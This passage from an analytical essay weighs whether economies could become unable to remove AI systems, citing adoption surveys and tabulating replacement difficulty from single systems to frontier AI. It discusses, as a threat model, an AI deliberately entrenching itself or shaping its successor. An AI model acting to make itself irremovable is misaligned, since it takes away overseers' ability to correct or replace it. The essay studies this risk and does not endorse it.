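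Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about the future, which current adoption figures can neither confirm nor refute. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. But an organisation that uses AI regularly may still be able to stop. Kharazian finds slow growth outside technology, finance and technical services, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. For now, deep dependence seems likely in some kinds of work but unlikely across the whole economy.

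Defenders of the objection can reply that they were answering the claim that one AI system could deliberately make itself impossible to remove, and that no single system causes a whole economy to rely on AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree, since their scenario doesn't require any AI to scheme. The reply therefore answers the claim about deliberate entrenchment, but it does nothing to protect the economy from dependence. A misaligned model would also be more dangerous in an economy that could not stop using AI, especially if the available replacements shared its fault. The remedy lies mostly with governments and industry bodies, which can require essential services to keep trained staff. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Either would be a better measure of dependence than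 the number of companies that pay for AI.

The table compares the five things an organisation, or a society, might find it cannot remove.

| Unit | Ease of replacement | Evidence | Is an AI's intention needed for entrenchment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single system | Easy if it only sends prompts, hard if it has long memory and many tools | 70% of companies that had replaced a production model needed at least a few weeks of engineering | No. Ordinary adaptation is enough, but a system could add to it |
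| Model version | Usually easy, and the provider can withdraw it at once | Anthropic disabled Fable 5 worldwide in one evening; most of its users left Sonnet 3.5 soon after Claude 4 came out | No. Attachment or a lack of substitutes is enough, but neither has lasted long |
| Model family | Upgrades don't remove it; a customer has to change provider, or the provider has to rebuild | Traits pass readily between small models with the same base and weakly between others; no known case of a released model deliberately shaping its successor | No for inheritance, yes for deliberate shaping |
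| Provider | Slow for heavy users, easier for new work | 11% changed vendor in a year, but OpenAI's share of spending fell from 50% to 27% in two; the Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude | No. The provider's commercial interest is enough |
| Frontier AI as a whole | No AI substitute exists, so it depends on staff, ordinary software or giving up the work | Mostly theoretical; surveys measure use and spending, which are poor guides to dependence | No. Competition is enough |
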